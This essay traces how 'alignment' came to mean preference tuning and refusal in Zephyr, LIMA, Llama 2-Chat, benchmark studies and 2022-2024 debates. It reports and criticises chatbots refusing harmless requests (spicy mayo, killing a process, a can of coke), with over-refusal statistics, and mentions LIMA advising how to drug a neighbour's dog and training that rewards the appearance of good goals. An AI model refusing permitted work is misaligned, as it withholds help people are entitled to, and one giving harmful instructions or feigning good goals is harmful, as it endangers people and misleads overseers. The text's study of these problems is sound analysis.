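Hugging Face built Zephyr from Mistral-7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters. The team first fine-tuned it on UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations written by GPT-3.5. The resulting model made capitalization errors and, when asked how to clean a car, replied that it had no personal experiences. The team then corrected the capitalization in the training data, filtered out such replies and kept about 200,000 conversations.

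The preferences came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four answers written by AI models. GPT-4 had scored the answers on qualities such as instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness. Tunstall and colleagues took the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one, so no human compared any answers. They then ran DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. Each training run took two to four hours on 16 A100s.

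Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 marks out of 10. Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with RLHF on a great deal of human feedback, scored 6.86. Zephyr scored slightly lower than Llama 2 Chat on AlpacaEval, a similar test, and was much worse than several commercial models at maths and coding. The team published the code and data through *The Alignment Handbook*, so anyone with the hardware could repeat the training.

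Tunstall and colleagues aimed for "intent alignment", by which they mean behaviour that matches users' preferences. Christiano uses the same term for an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants. Tunstall and colleagues say that intent alignment was difficult to quantify until benchmarks appeared such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which scores a model's responses out of 10. Neither benchmark directly measures what a model is trying to do.

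*Zephyr: Direct Distillation of LM Alignment* says that its main aim is a helpful model and that it doesn't consider safety, such as whether Zephyr produces harmful text or gives illegal advice. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B β* adds that removing the "in-built alignment" of the training data raised the model's MT-Bench score. "Alignment" there seems to mean refusals and similar caution, so removing it made the model more aligned in the paper's sense of being helpful.

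### LIMA: a thousand examples

Meta had meanwhile asked how little training would be enough. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning or preference data. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and took the last 50 from an academic collection. The prompts varied widely, but all the answers were in the style of a helpful assistant.

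Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58%, and text-davinci-003's in 65%. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's in the other 57% of cases.

The win over text-davinci-003 seems to support Christiano's view that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF, since OpenAI had trained that model with human feedback. But the two models had different base models, so the result can't isolate the effect of RLHF. Zhou and colleagues also wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves, and they admit that the people who wrote the training prompts had been in contact with those who wrote the test prompts.

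"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" explains its result with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users. A small experiment on conversation fits this well. When the training data contained no dialogues, 45% of the LIMA model's turns in test conversations were excellent. Adding 30 dialogues raised that to 76%.

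"Alignment" in this hypothesis means roughly what Ouyang and colleagues meant by following instructions, and in that sense the hypothesis is plausible and useful. Zhou and colleagues don't apply it to catastrophic risk, where it would be startling because it would mean that a thousand good answers could determine what a powerful AI is trying to do. They do, however, write of "tackling the complex issues of alignment with a simple approach".

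LIMA's safety test shows that training a model on the format of an assistant's answers does little to guarantee that the answers are safe. Only 13 of the training examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. LIMA answered 80% of 30 sensitive prompts safely, but only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet, LIMA recommended a drug and explained how to give it, all in the tone of a helpful assistant.

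If tuning mostly selects a style, dangerous knowledge from pretraining is still in the model. Latent Space's hosts say that preference tuning makes instructions for writing computer viruses harder to extract but doesn't erase them. As *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out, experiments like *LIMA*'s show only that superficial methods work to some degree, and leave open how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that the hypothesis's supporters have argued for different things. Some point to how few examples a model needs, others to how few of its parameters have to change, and others to what a good prompt can do alone. Critics have exploited the vagueness of words like "knowledge" and "capabilities".

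### What a win rate measures

Open-source developers needed a quick way to tell whether their tuning had worked, and human evaluation was slow and expensive. Two benchmarks met this need. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, roleplay, maths and coding, while AlpacaEval has 805 single questions, mostly about helpfulness. AlpacaEval originally used GPT-4 to compare each of a model's answers with one from text-davinci-003, and the model's score was the percentage of comparisons it won. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), other developers added over 100 models to the ranking.

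Decent evidence supported using an AI judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other.

The wording of the evaluation prompt could still decide which method won. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which summary was better, it preferred DPO to PPO in 47% of cases. When they also asked which was more concise, it preferred DPO in 54%, closer to the 58% from human judges. GPT-4 tended to favor long, repetitive summaries when the prompt didn't mention concision.

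AlpacaEval had the same weakness, and developers could raise their win rate by making answers longer. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the second version uses a statistical model to estimate what the judge would have preferred if length had played no part. This adjustment brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots.

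Another problem with Zephyr's scores is that GPT-4 selected the preferred answers in the training data and also graded both tests. As in the AWS exercise, a model that has only learned to match the judge's preferences will score well. GPT-4 is a far better judge than the hate-speech classifier in that exercise, but anything it consistently misjudges would affect both the training and the tests.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether scores like these measure safety or just how capable a model is. They collected results for 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and defined the capabilities score as the single weighted combination of those results that best captured the differences between the models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each supposed safety benchmark, and measured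 how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark. Some of their results are below, with all benchmarks scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Answers that an AI judge rates highly | 78.7% |
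| Chatbot Arena | Answers that users vote for | 62.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so MT-Bench looks much like another capability test. Some base models, with no tuning for chat, beat many chat models on it. Ren and colleagues didn't include AlpacaEval in their main comparison, but its ranking is so close to Chatbot Arena's that it would probably have given a similar result.

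"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" defines "safetywashing" as passing off work as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves everything else. For example, a company could train a larger model and report its better MT-Bench score as progress on alignment. The paper also discusses the argument that the field had reduced human values to preferences about tasks such as summarising and coding, which it calls "business alignment". It lists this among arguments that rely too much on intuition to settle anything without data, but the argument describes MT-Bench's questions well.

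The correlations are across different models, so they don't show that preference tuning leaves a given model unchanged. Shen and colleagues raised a 70-billion-parameter model's MT-Bench score from 7.96 to 8.13 with RLHF, and more pretraining can't explain that gain because the base model was the same. Ren and colleagues reply that people tend to stop holding the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular. They seem right about public rankings, which compare small and large models on one list. But even a fair before-and-after test on MT-Bench would show only that GPT-4 rates the answers more highly, not that the model had become harder to misuse or less likely to flatter.

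### The builders' case

The people who wrote this software can fairly answer that they used "alignment" in its ordinary technical sense, since programmers normally name functions after terms in the literature. OpenAI's alignment researchers had applied the word to instruction-following in 2022, and others kept using it that way. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces DPO as an "alternative alignment method", and few readers of that chapter would expect a discussion of superintelligence.

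People who fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models did not claim to be preventing a catastrophe. Zephyr, a model of that size, was poor at maths. Its makers stated what they meant by alignment and what they had left out. Lambert warned against reading too much into the training. He told Latent Space's listeners that when a company trains a model on written principles, "that doesn't mean the model believes these things". He found the term "preference model" a little annoying because nothing in such a model's design defines what a preference is.

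This is a good defence against the charge of claiming to have solved catastrophic risk, but a weaker defence of the word "safe". NVIDIA told developers that its algorithms make models safer and more harmless, but Shen and colleagues reported the small rise on MT-Bench, which doesn't test for harm, to show the quality of their RLHF run. An engineer could believe that running the toolkit had made a model safe to release when it still posed quite ordinary dangers.

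Hugging Face has since come to call *TRL* a library for post-training, but others kept the word "alignment". NVIDIA still promised "more safe, harmless, and helpful" models in its 2025 documentation for *NeMo-Aligner*, and Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAlign*, invited developers to get their language model "aligned with minimal annotations".

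## Alignment understood as refusal, 2022 to 2024

When alignment is a step in a training script, developers can leave it out, and in 2023 some began to do so and to advertise the resulting models. Paul Christiano had warned of something similar on 13 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, he wrote that people frustrated with over-cautious chatbots might take the whole problem of alignment to be "making AI systems inoffensive".

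### Christiano's warning and Casper's reply

Christiano used "alignment" much as he had in 2018, to mean getting an AI to try to do what its designer wants. His main reason for working on it was the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction, which he put at around 10–20%. He thought existing systems were misaligned in a milder way. ChatGPT made up facts and defended them when challenged, and AI systems said offensive things their developers didn't want them to say. Fixing such faults gave researchers practice on real problems. He was most interested in honesty, which he expected to become harder and more important once people can't verify what an AI tells them.

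He worried that companies would use the same techniques to make their products extremely inoffensive and then present those products as alignment's main successes. People who disliked the products would come to dislike alignment, and a company's content policy would end up hurting work on preventing a catastrophe.

Christiano separated the ability to control a model from the choice of what to do with it. If researchers solved alignment, one developer could let its model write sexual content or comment on politics, and another could forbid both. Customers would pick the AI they liked, and legislators would set limits. As an alignment researcher, he took no side on these choices. He wanted to push for only one decision, that developers not deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone.

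The distinction is sound, but a user who gets a refusal can't tell whether the company wanted it or the training went wrong. Christiano had also used offensive output as an example of misalignment. He meant output that the company didn't want, but a hurried reader could easily miss that condition.

Some commenters thought the backlash had already begun. One said that Stability AI had delayed Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator, to retrain it without sexual images, and that annoyed users were now buying hardware to train their own models. Another complained that alignment had turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics". A third wanted OpenAI to state prominently that ChatGPT was aligned to raters OpenAI had selected, so that users would be angry with the company rather than with the idea of steering a model.

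Another, more serious objection was that if only a few companies can build powerful AI, a technique that makes AI obey its designer gives those companies a great deal of power, and people might reasonably resent the technique itself. Christiano answered that anyone who fears this should oppose AI development directly, because hoping that nobody can control AI is a poor defence.

Stephen Casper, first author of the survey of RLHF's problems, called his response "a reply but not an objection". Casper agreed that the backlash Christiano described could happen, but he wanted safety researchers to put much more emphasis on present-day applications, for three reasons:

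- Harms that fall short of extinction, such as discrimination or unemployment, matter in themselves.
- Solving them should produce tools and laws that people can adapt for more dangerous systems. A good recommender system, for example, has to infer what people truly want as distinct from what they seem to want, which is close to the problem of raters who reward convincing answers.
- Researchers who work on present harms ought to be allies, and many felt that the existential-safety community dismissed them.

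Casper thought this dismissal was a much bigger cause of backlash than inoffensive chatbots. He called that "empirically, overwhelmingly clear", but his evidence was a number of conversations over the previous few months. A commenter argued almost the reverse, saying that the people building AI saw most researchers of near-term harms as "annoying scolds and culture warriors", so existential-safety researchers should keep their distance from them if they wanted to influence the builders. Both Casper and the commenter could be right, since they had different audiences in mind.

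### Hartford's "Uncensored Models"

In May 2023, Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer who tunes open models, explained in *Uncensored Models* why he had released versions of several popular chatbots that rarely refuse a request.

He describes alignment as what stops a model from "doing bad things", such as teaching someone to make bombs, and observes that it also gives the model a liberal political slant. Open models acquired this alignment because their developers tuned them on answers written by ChatGPT, which OpenAI's alignment team had trained, and some of those answers were refusals. He writes that a model "learns alignment" by learning when to refuse and how to word the refusal. In one example from the data, the prompt is to imagine being a spy and hide the words "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success, and the answer is a refusal to assist with espionage.

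That account of inheritance is plausible, and it matters for what open-source developers believed. Many of them found a refusal policy in their data that they had never chosen. Some of it was silly, and it was called "alignment".

Hartford says OpenAI's alignment is "actually pretty good" for general purposes and that public chatbots should resist dangerous questions. He adds that alignment protects the company politically and legally. He wants other models as well, partly because American popular culture isn't the only one, and he argues that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve a model of their own. He also objects that aligned models interfere with legitimate work, such as writing a novel with murderers in it. Finally, he argues that he owns his computer, so a model running on it should do what he wants, as his toaster and car do, and answer his question without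 "arguing with me".

His last argument is that people should be able to add whichever alignment they prefer, which requires a model without any to start from. The model card for one of his releases, QuixiAI's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*, likewise describes a model that "doesn't have alignment built-in", so that users can add alignment "of any sort" themselves, for example with RLHF. The card also writes "alignment / moralizing", as if they were the same thing. Later that year, Hugging Face's model card for Zephyr similarly referred to "in-built alignment".

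Hartford's models were aligned by the definition OpenAI used for InstructGPT. He explains that developers tune a base model to be helpful and obey the user, and he keeps that tuning. The models he calls unaligned follow instructions more reliably than the originals did. He and Christiano also nearly agree about policy, since both want developers and customers to choose what a model will talk about.

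Whether alignment can be added later depends on what the word means. Adding a content policy later is a sensible plan for a chatbot with 13 billion parameters. In Christiano's sense, an unaligned model isn't trying to do what its designer wants, and a very capable one might prevent anyone from aligning it later. Hartford's essay is about who sets the rules for a tool and doesn't discuss such systems.

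One reader asked Hartford how he could recognise a biased answer without putting his own bias in its place, a fair question that the essay doesn't answer. Hartford did publish a reply written by GPT-4, *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, in which he granted that "both sides have validity" and added that his own argument was "of course, correct".

### Spicy mayonnaise and cans of coke

After Meta released Llama 2-Chat in July 2023, people who had no interest in uncensored models began to complain too. Lambert's *Llama 2 follow-up*, written within days of the release, reports that the model refused to explain how to make spicy mayo or how to kill a process (stop a running program). He called the model "very annoying to use".

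Lambert relayed a popular theory that Meta had applied RLHF for too long. He explained that reward models predict people's choices correctly only 65–75% of the time, so a chatbot trained too hard against one will overdo whatever the reward model scores highly. Stiennon and colleagues had found the same effect with summaries. If the theory is right, Llama 2-Chat refused to discuss mayonnaise because training had missed what Meta wanted. The refusal would then be a small case of misalignment, although it looked like too much alignment to an annoyed user.

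Meta's paper reported false refusals on about 0.05% of prompts, a figure that the post *Llama we doing this again* dismissed as absurd. A commenter pointed out that the figure applied only to Meta's dataset of ordinary helpfulness prompts. Lambert notes that Meta also reported a rate as high as 27% on borderline prompts, which sound risky but aren't.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this fault with 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, 25 in each of ten types. Some use a violent word innocently, and others concern video games, definitions, historical events or fictional characters. The test also has 200 unsafe questions, which the researchers wrote by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process became one about killing a person. Three of the researchers marked the models' answers by hand, with two marking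 each answer. They counted an answer as a partial refusal if it both refused and complied, as when a model declined to help "kill time" at an airport and then listed ways to pass the time.

| Model | Safe questions fully refused | Safe questions partly refused | Unsafe questions fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B with Meta's original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B without it | 14% | 15.6% | 0% |
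| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 0.5% |

Meta originally gave Llama 2-Chat a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. With this prompt, the model refused to say where to buy a can of coke and fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in harmless contexts, including one about how to kill someone in Call of Duty. Without it, the model still declined to help a user beat their partner at checkers, on the grounds that this was unethical. Meta stopped using the prompt by default after an early version of these results and other criticism.

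Röttger and colleagues think the models react to individual words more than to the meaning of a sentence. Words like "killing" may have appeared mostly in dangerous requests during safety training. They couldn't check, because neither Meta nor Mistral had published its training data. They designed their questions to trigger refusals, so the refusal rates are much higher than an ordinary user would have seen. They also say that refusing a safe question isn't as bad as answering a dangerous one, and that companies may reasonably accept some unnecessary refusals to prevent dangerous answers.

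In the table, GPT-4 fully answered only one unsafe question and still refused far fewer safe ones than Llama 2-Chat did. Most of Llama 2-Chat's excess caution therefore made it no safer on this test. *FalseReject* (2025) reports that eight later models, including versions of Llama 3 and Claude 3.5, still refused an average of 12% of the safe XSTest questions, as judged by an AI model.

### The tax acquires a political meaning

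In 2022, OpenAI's researchers used "alignment tax" to mean the benchmark scores InstructGPT had lost. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, was among the first to broaden the term. His *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* distinguishes lost performance, the expense of alignment work, and the delay that work causes before release. He measures lost performance by the extra computing a model needs to make up for it. If an aligned model has to attempt every task twice to match the unaligned version, the tax is 100%.

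Leike then applies the idea to refusals. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that made some legitimate uses harder, which he counts as a performance tax. He says the same of a language model that refuses legitimate requests. This is a natural extension, because a refused customer loses something and can switch to a competitor with fewer restrictions. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney did spread more widely than DALL·E 2, although Leike cautions that they differed in other ways too.

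Refusals can lower a model's benchmark score. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that the smallest Llama 2-Chat model refused 51.4% of a set of opinion questions. The model also refused every question in the "moral scenario" part of MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test where a refusal earns no marks.

Journalists brought politics into the discussion of alignment. Analytics India Magazine's *Uncensored Models Outperform Aligned Language Models*, from 2023, attributes the alignment tax to developers' attempts to make a model as aligned and as "politically correct" as possible. It puts much of the blame on RLHF and mentions users who found ChatGPT too "woke". Its evidence includes one of Hartford's models, which ranked near the top of a public leaderboard, but it compares that model with LLaMA and Falcon rather than with the same model before Hartford changed it. Lambert warned that summer that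 developers could climb the same leaderboard by tuning on data similar to its tests. The article also counts LIMA's ties with GPT-4 as wins.

Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023), in *The Poison of Alignment*, made a better comparison. They tuned models with and without this kind of answer in the training data, and the models tuned with it did 4–33% worse on reasoning benchmarks. These lost scores are the tax in its original sense. Yet they describe alignment as "reinforcing models to not respond" to some requests, whereas the InstructGPT team had complained that GPT-3 failed to respond to requests.

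By that summer, some writers were citing the supposed damage to ChatGPT as evidence against fears of catastrophe. National Review's *To Avoid Answering ‘Dangerous Questions,’ ChatGPT Had to Be Dumbed Down* begins with the open letter that had called for a pause in training because of a possible "loss of control of our civilization". It replies that ChatGPT has turned out to be just another tool of its makers, who made it stupider to promote left-wing views. To show that safety work was the cause, it cites a guess by an NVIDIA developer, Jim Fan, who spoke of a "lobotomy". An OpenAI vice president, Peter Welinder, denied that GPT-4 had got dumber. Even if Fan was right, a company's success in making a weak model cautious is very weak evidence that anyone could control a much stronger one.

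The older meaning remained in use alongside the new ones. *Safety Tax* (2025) measures how much reasoning accuracy a model loses in safety training. A current glossary for developers, *Alignment Tax*, describes the capability a model loses when its makers train it to be "helpful, safe, and on-brand". It still cites the early benchmark losses.

### Among whom the prediction came true

Christiano was right about some of the people who tuned open models. Within six months of his warning, Hartford was using "alignment" to mean refusals and political slant, and by August Bekbayev and colleagues had used the word in a similar sense in a research paper. Companies noticed the demand for uncensored models. Watkins reports in *Perplexity's New Uncensored Model* that Perplexity, the AI search company, promoted models that answer "without imposing moral judgments or limitations". The investment firm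 Andreessen Horowitz gave Hartford a grant, according to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*.

Casper's explanation of the backlash doesn't fit these developers well. Hartford objects to the measures companies took against present harms. He never complains that safety researchers neglect those harms, so paying more attention to them would hardly have won him over.

Others were just as annoyed but didn't draw the conclusion Christiano feared. Lambert disliked Llama 2-Chat's refusals and blamed imperfect reward models and missing evaluations. Röttger and colleagues called the fault "exaggerated safety" and treated it as something to measure and repair. Both had studied how the training works, which probably made it easier to see a refusal as an error.

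Christiano thought frustration would lead people to equate alignment with inoffensiveness, but the cause seems to have been broader. By June 2023, AWS was teaching a definition close to that in its course and presenting it as a good thing, so users angry at AI companies could have learned the definition from those companies. Hartford and the AWS instructors largely agreed on what alignment was, but disagreed about how much of it a model should have.

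The last part of the prediction, that the confusion would weaken efforts to prevent a catastrophe, has much less support. National Review did use ChatGPT's caution to dismiss fears of losing control. Fortune (2023) reported that the investor Marc Andreessen attacked warnings about AI as a "moral panic" and told readers not to let "the thought police suppress A.I." But he had several arguments against regulating AI, and nothing suggests that an over-cautious chatbot had changed his mind. Hartford didn't argue against work on catastrophic risk.

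Christiano's underlying distinction has held up well. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97% of one set of prompts about biological research, while DeepSeek R1 refused none. Part of that gap must come from what each company chose to allow, and a refusal rate alone can't show how well either company controls what its model is trying to do.

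## The dispute over what "alignment" should mean, 2022 to 2024

Safety researchers also argued about the word, which mattered more to them than to the developers who trained refusals out of chatbots. Some thought AI companies had taken a term for preventing catastrophe and applied it to product quality. Others answered that the term had never had such a clear meaning. Critics of the whole enterprise saw it as ordinary product development labeled as safety work. Several people who had built RLHF thought it deserved the name "alignment" as long as nobody took it to be all of alignment.

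### "AI notkilleveryoneism"

In October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Nate Soares explained in *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* why he preferred "alignment" to "safety". At the time, Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had worked on controlling superhuman AI since long before language models. He complained that "safety" makes people think of a harmless but useless machine, when the hard part is building one that is both powerful and safe. But he added that "alignment" was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and that he might need a new word soon. A reader replied that the word was already broken, since OpenAI had billed InstructGPT as alignment and it didn't seem to help reduce existential risk.

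The half-joking new term was "AI notkilleveryoneism". In March, MIRI (2023) published a post about a class of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem", with the older term in brackets. The new name clearly didn't refer to customer service, but it committed its users to the forecast that an AI takeover would kill everyone. Some people who fear that AI will take control don't expect it to kill literally everyone, and one of them asked others to avoid such language unless they were confident that it would.

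People disagreed about who had broadened the meaning of "alignment". Richard Ngo at first wrote in his essay *Defining alignment research* that the alignment community had caused some of the confusion by describing models as more or less "aligned". A commenter objected that the habit "started with OpenAI and ChatGPT" and that most senior alignment researchers had been very hesitant about it. Ngo removed the passage. Other commenters then found earlier cases in a paper from Anthropic seven months before ChatGPT, OpenAI's InstructGPT announcement of January 2022, and OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, its model for writing code.

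The complaint about dilution holds up better in a weaker form. Alignment researchers at two companies, rather than outsiders, widened the term before ChatGPT was released, and colleagues elsewhere objected at the time. The companies' products then spread the wider meaning to a far larger audience.

The term "safety" had already broadened in the same way. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an essay by a founding research director of AISI, the British government's AI safety institute, recalls that people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015, partly to look more respectable, since the phrase also covered things like stopping self-driving cars from crashing. It became too broad, and by 2021 many of them preferred the more specific "alignment". A researcher recently told the essay's author, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". These terms seem to broaden because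 they are respectable. "Notkilleveryoneism" may be too undignified to broaden, but few companies will use it on a course page for the same reason.

### Was the word ever clear?

Christiano thought the complaint about dilution got the history wrong. When someone wrote on a forum that the goal of alignment is for AI not to kill everyone, he replied that the word had never meant that. He had first met it in Stuart Russell's phrase "value alignment", which meant matching an AI's objective to human values. MIRI's first definition, as far as he knew, was an AI that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Christiano had called his own subject "AI control" until 2017, when MIRI and one of its staff suggested he switch to "alignment". All of these cover much more than avoiding extinction.

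Christiano liked "notkilleveryoneism" as a name for one narrow part of the work, but he had little patience with MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaints about linguistic drift. Yudkowsky had used "alignment" for all the research needed to build very advanced AI that has good effects when someone runs it. Christiano called this "an absolutely terrible definition". Under it, people can't decide whether a project counts as alignment until they agree on which problems will matter, and they disagree about that. He thought the community had defined its terms badly and had built predictions into the definitions without saying so.

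The person Christiano was answering agreed that the written definitions of alignment were broad, but argued that their context was narrower. Bostrom didn't have gender bias in mind when he wrote about a superintelligence harming its makers' interests, this person said, and forum posts about alignment were mostly about extinction. They also expected wide agreement outside the big laboratories that getting GPT to understand and follow instructions was capability work. Christiano replied that teaching a model to understand instructions makes it more capable, but training it to follow instructions it already understands is alignment.

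By this test, much of what RLHF did to GPT-3 counts as alignment. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the second half of the AISI director's essay, points out that GPT-3 could already do most of what ChatGPT later did, given clever prompting. Someone who typed a list pairing "Strawberry" with "Fraise" and "Orange" with "Orange", then ended with "Apple", could expect "Pomme". But the model did not tend to do such things on request until it was trained to. A problem that many AI researchers had dismissed very quickly became central to their work.

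But the essay also says that when the term became popular, its definition stopped including motive. Safety researchers had meant getting an AI to *want* to do what people want, whereas the wider field meant getting language models to *do* it, which is much easier to measure.

A second ambiguity was about who chooses the goal. *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* distinguishes "aimability", the ability to point an AI at a goal, from "goalcraft", working out which goal to give it. Its author asked Twitter users which of these "AI alignment" meant, and they split about evenly. Informal polls can't show what practitioners in general thought, but the result fits Christiano's view that the people most attached to the word hadn't settled its meaning. The Harvard Gazette gave its readers both an alarming and a mild sense of "alignment" when it picked it as a word of the year. *Alignment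 is one of six words of the year* quotes the entry, which begins with AI that has goals of its own and then describes a "milder form" about bias and deepfakes.

### Four ways to fill an empty word

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues argued in *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023) that "alignment" had no fixed meaning. They borrowed the term "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, who used it for a word that everyone can support because it has no agreed meaning, and that powerful groups can therefore define for themselves. Hardly anybody objects to AI that is "aligned with human values", but to train a model, someone has to hire raters and write their instructions, which requires deciding what "aligned" means.

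Kirk and colleagues suggest that the makers of a dataset answer two questions. One is which traits they are collecting judgements about. They may ask a broad question, such as which answer is better, or a specific one about a named trait such as honesty. The other is who decides what the words mean. The makers can prescribe a meaning in detailed guidelines, or let the raters apply their own. The answers give a grid with four cells, and existing datasets fall into all of them:

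| | The makers define the terms | The raters use their own understanding |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad question** | Stiennon and colleagues asked which summary was best, but told labellers at length what a good summary does | Chatbot Arena asks visitors which of two answers is better, without explaining "better" |
| **Named traits** | OpenAI's guidelines for ChatGPT's reviewers covered political bias and controversy, with worked examples and edge cases | Anthropic asked about helpfulness and harmlessness, but let crowdworkers interpret both words "as they see fit" |

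How disagreement between raters is treated depends on who defines the terms. If the makers have defined them, disagreement suggests that a rater misread the guidelines, and the makers will try to raise the rate of agreement. If the raters are using their own judgement, their disagreement may be the most interesting thing in the data. Kirk and colleagues point out that an early OpenAI paper on RLHF takes both approaches on one page, calling the judging of summaries subjective and then discussing averaging away the "noise".

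They want developers to say which cell their work falls in, but don't recommend any one cell. This would have helped readers of many tutorials. "Aligned" can mean that visitors to a website like the model, if it was tuned on Chatbot Arena votes, or that it follows company policy, if it was tuned on OpenAI's guidelines. Leaving the definition to raters still raises a question of power, since a few American crowdworkers may end up deciding how a model treats everyone else.

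But "empty" is too strong. Christiano had used one definition for years, and a word with several definite meanings is overloaded, which is a different problem with a different remedy. The grid also has no place for alignment against catastrophic risk. Kirk and colleagues mention "far-future notions of 'x-risk'" only once, in a footnote, at the end of a list of meanings people give the word. Both of their questions are about how people rate outputs. A model whose goal is its raters' approval and a model whose goal is to help them could fall into any of the four cells, and a developer couldn't tell from even the best documentation which one they had.

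### Product development "in disguise"

In *What is 'AI alignment'?*, published in July 2023, Snoswell complained that many people in Silicon Valley saw safety through the "speculative lens" of alignment and so missed bias, misuse and the exploitation of workers. The computer scientist Jessica Dai made almost the opposite complaint that year in The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*. She argued that what companies called alignment was all too ordinary, and that financial incentives often turn it into "product development in disguise". They can both be right, because Snoswell was criticizing the stated purpose of alignment, while Dai was criticizing the work companies did in its name.

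Dai thinks RLHF is almost perfectly designed for making better products, and calls focus groups the original version of it. She gives two reasons to doubt that it does much to prevent catastrophe.

The values are convenient. It is easier to write down what makes a chatbot generally useful than to write down values that would somehow prevent a disaster, and easier to take a rough average of people's opinions than to deal with their disagreements. Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are reasonable things to want from a chatbot, and she notes that they were also Claude's biggest selling point.

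She also argues that the training is superficial. It teaches a chatbot to sound good, but may leave the underlying model largely unchanged. Dai asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. One produced "Mei Ling" and the other "Mei Chen", and both students were shy, studious and chafing at their parents' expectations. This was a single prompt, but it shows how a model that never uses a slur can still reproduce a stereotype. Her better example comes from Anthropic's published principles for Claude, some of which favor the response that "indicates" or "implies" that the AI has good goals, so the training rewards a model for giving that impression.

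This is very close to what Ngo and colleagues say about appearing harmless and being harmless, though Dai regards most talk of extinction as hype. She thinks such talk advertises AI as powerful enough to trust with important decisions, and that a catastrophe could happen only if people had handed those decisions over to it. She doesn't call for an end to alignment research, and she accepts that OpenAI and Anthropic might both build products and prevent disasters, but she finds it "a bit too coincidental" that the main research directions suit the products so well.

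The coincidence has an innocent explanation. Alignment researchers were looking for methods with a low alignment tax, and a successful one would look just like what Dai describes. This is a good answer to the suspicion that alignment work must be fake because it sells, but it gives no reason to believe the claim Dai doubted, that a method that sells also prevents catastrophes.

Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, attack the three criteria one at a time. They accept that RLHF has improved language models in various ways, but call it "woefully insufficient for leading to AI safety and ethical AI". Among their points:

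- On harmlessness, Anthropic's method of AI feedback asks which of two responses is *less* harmful. If both are harmful, training still rewards one of them.
- On honesty, "I'm not sure" is just more text. A model may give those words a very high probability whatever the state of its knowledge, or waver between several answers that all sound certain. Rewarding hedged language therefore needn't make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy.
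- On helpfulness, training makes a chatbot easier to talk to partly by making it seem human. A reply that begins "I'm sorry" suggests a feeling that, in their view, the system doesn't have, so some users will trust it more than they should.

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also quote a sentence from Askell and colleagues that the courses left out. In it, Askell and colleagues call the criteria "at least somewhat subjective" and write that those who deploy an AI will have to take responsibility for how alignment is defined and how far they have achieved it. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues see little sign that this changed anyone's practice.

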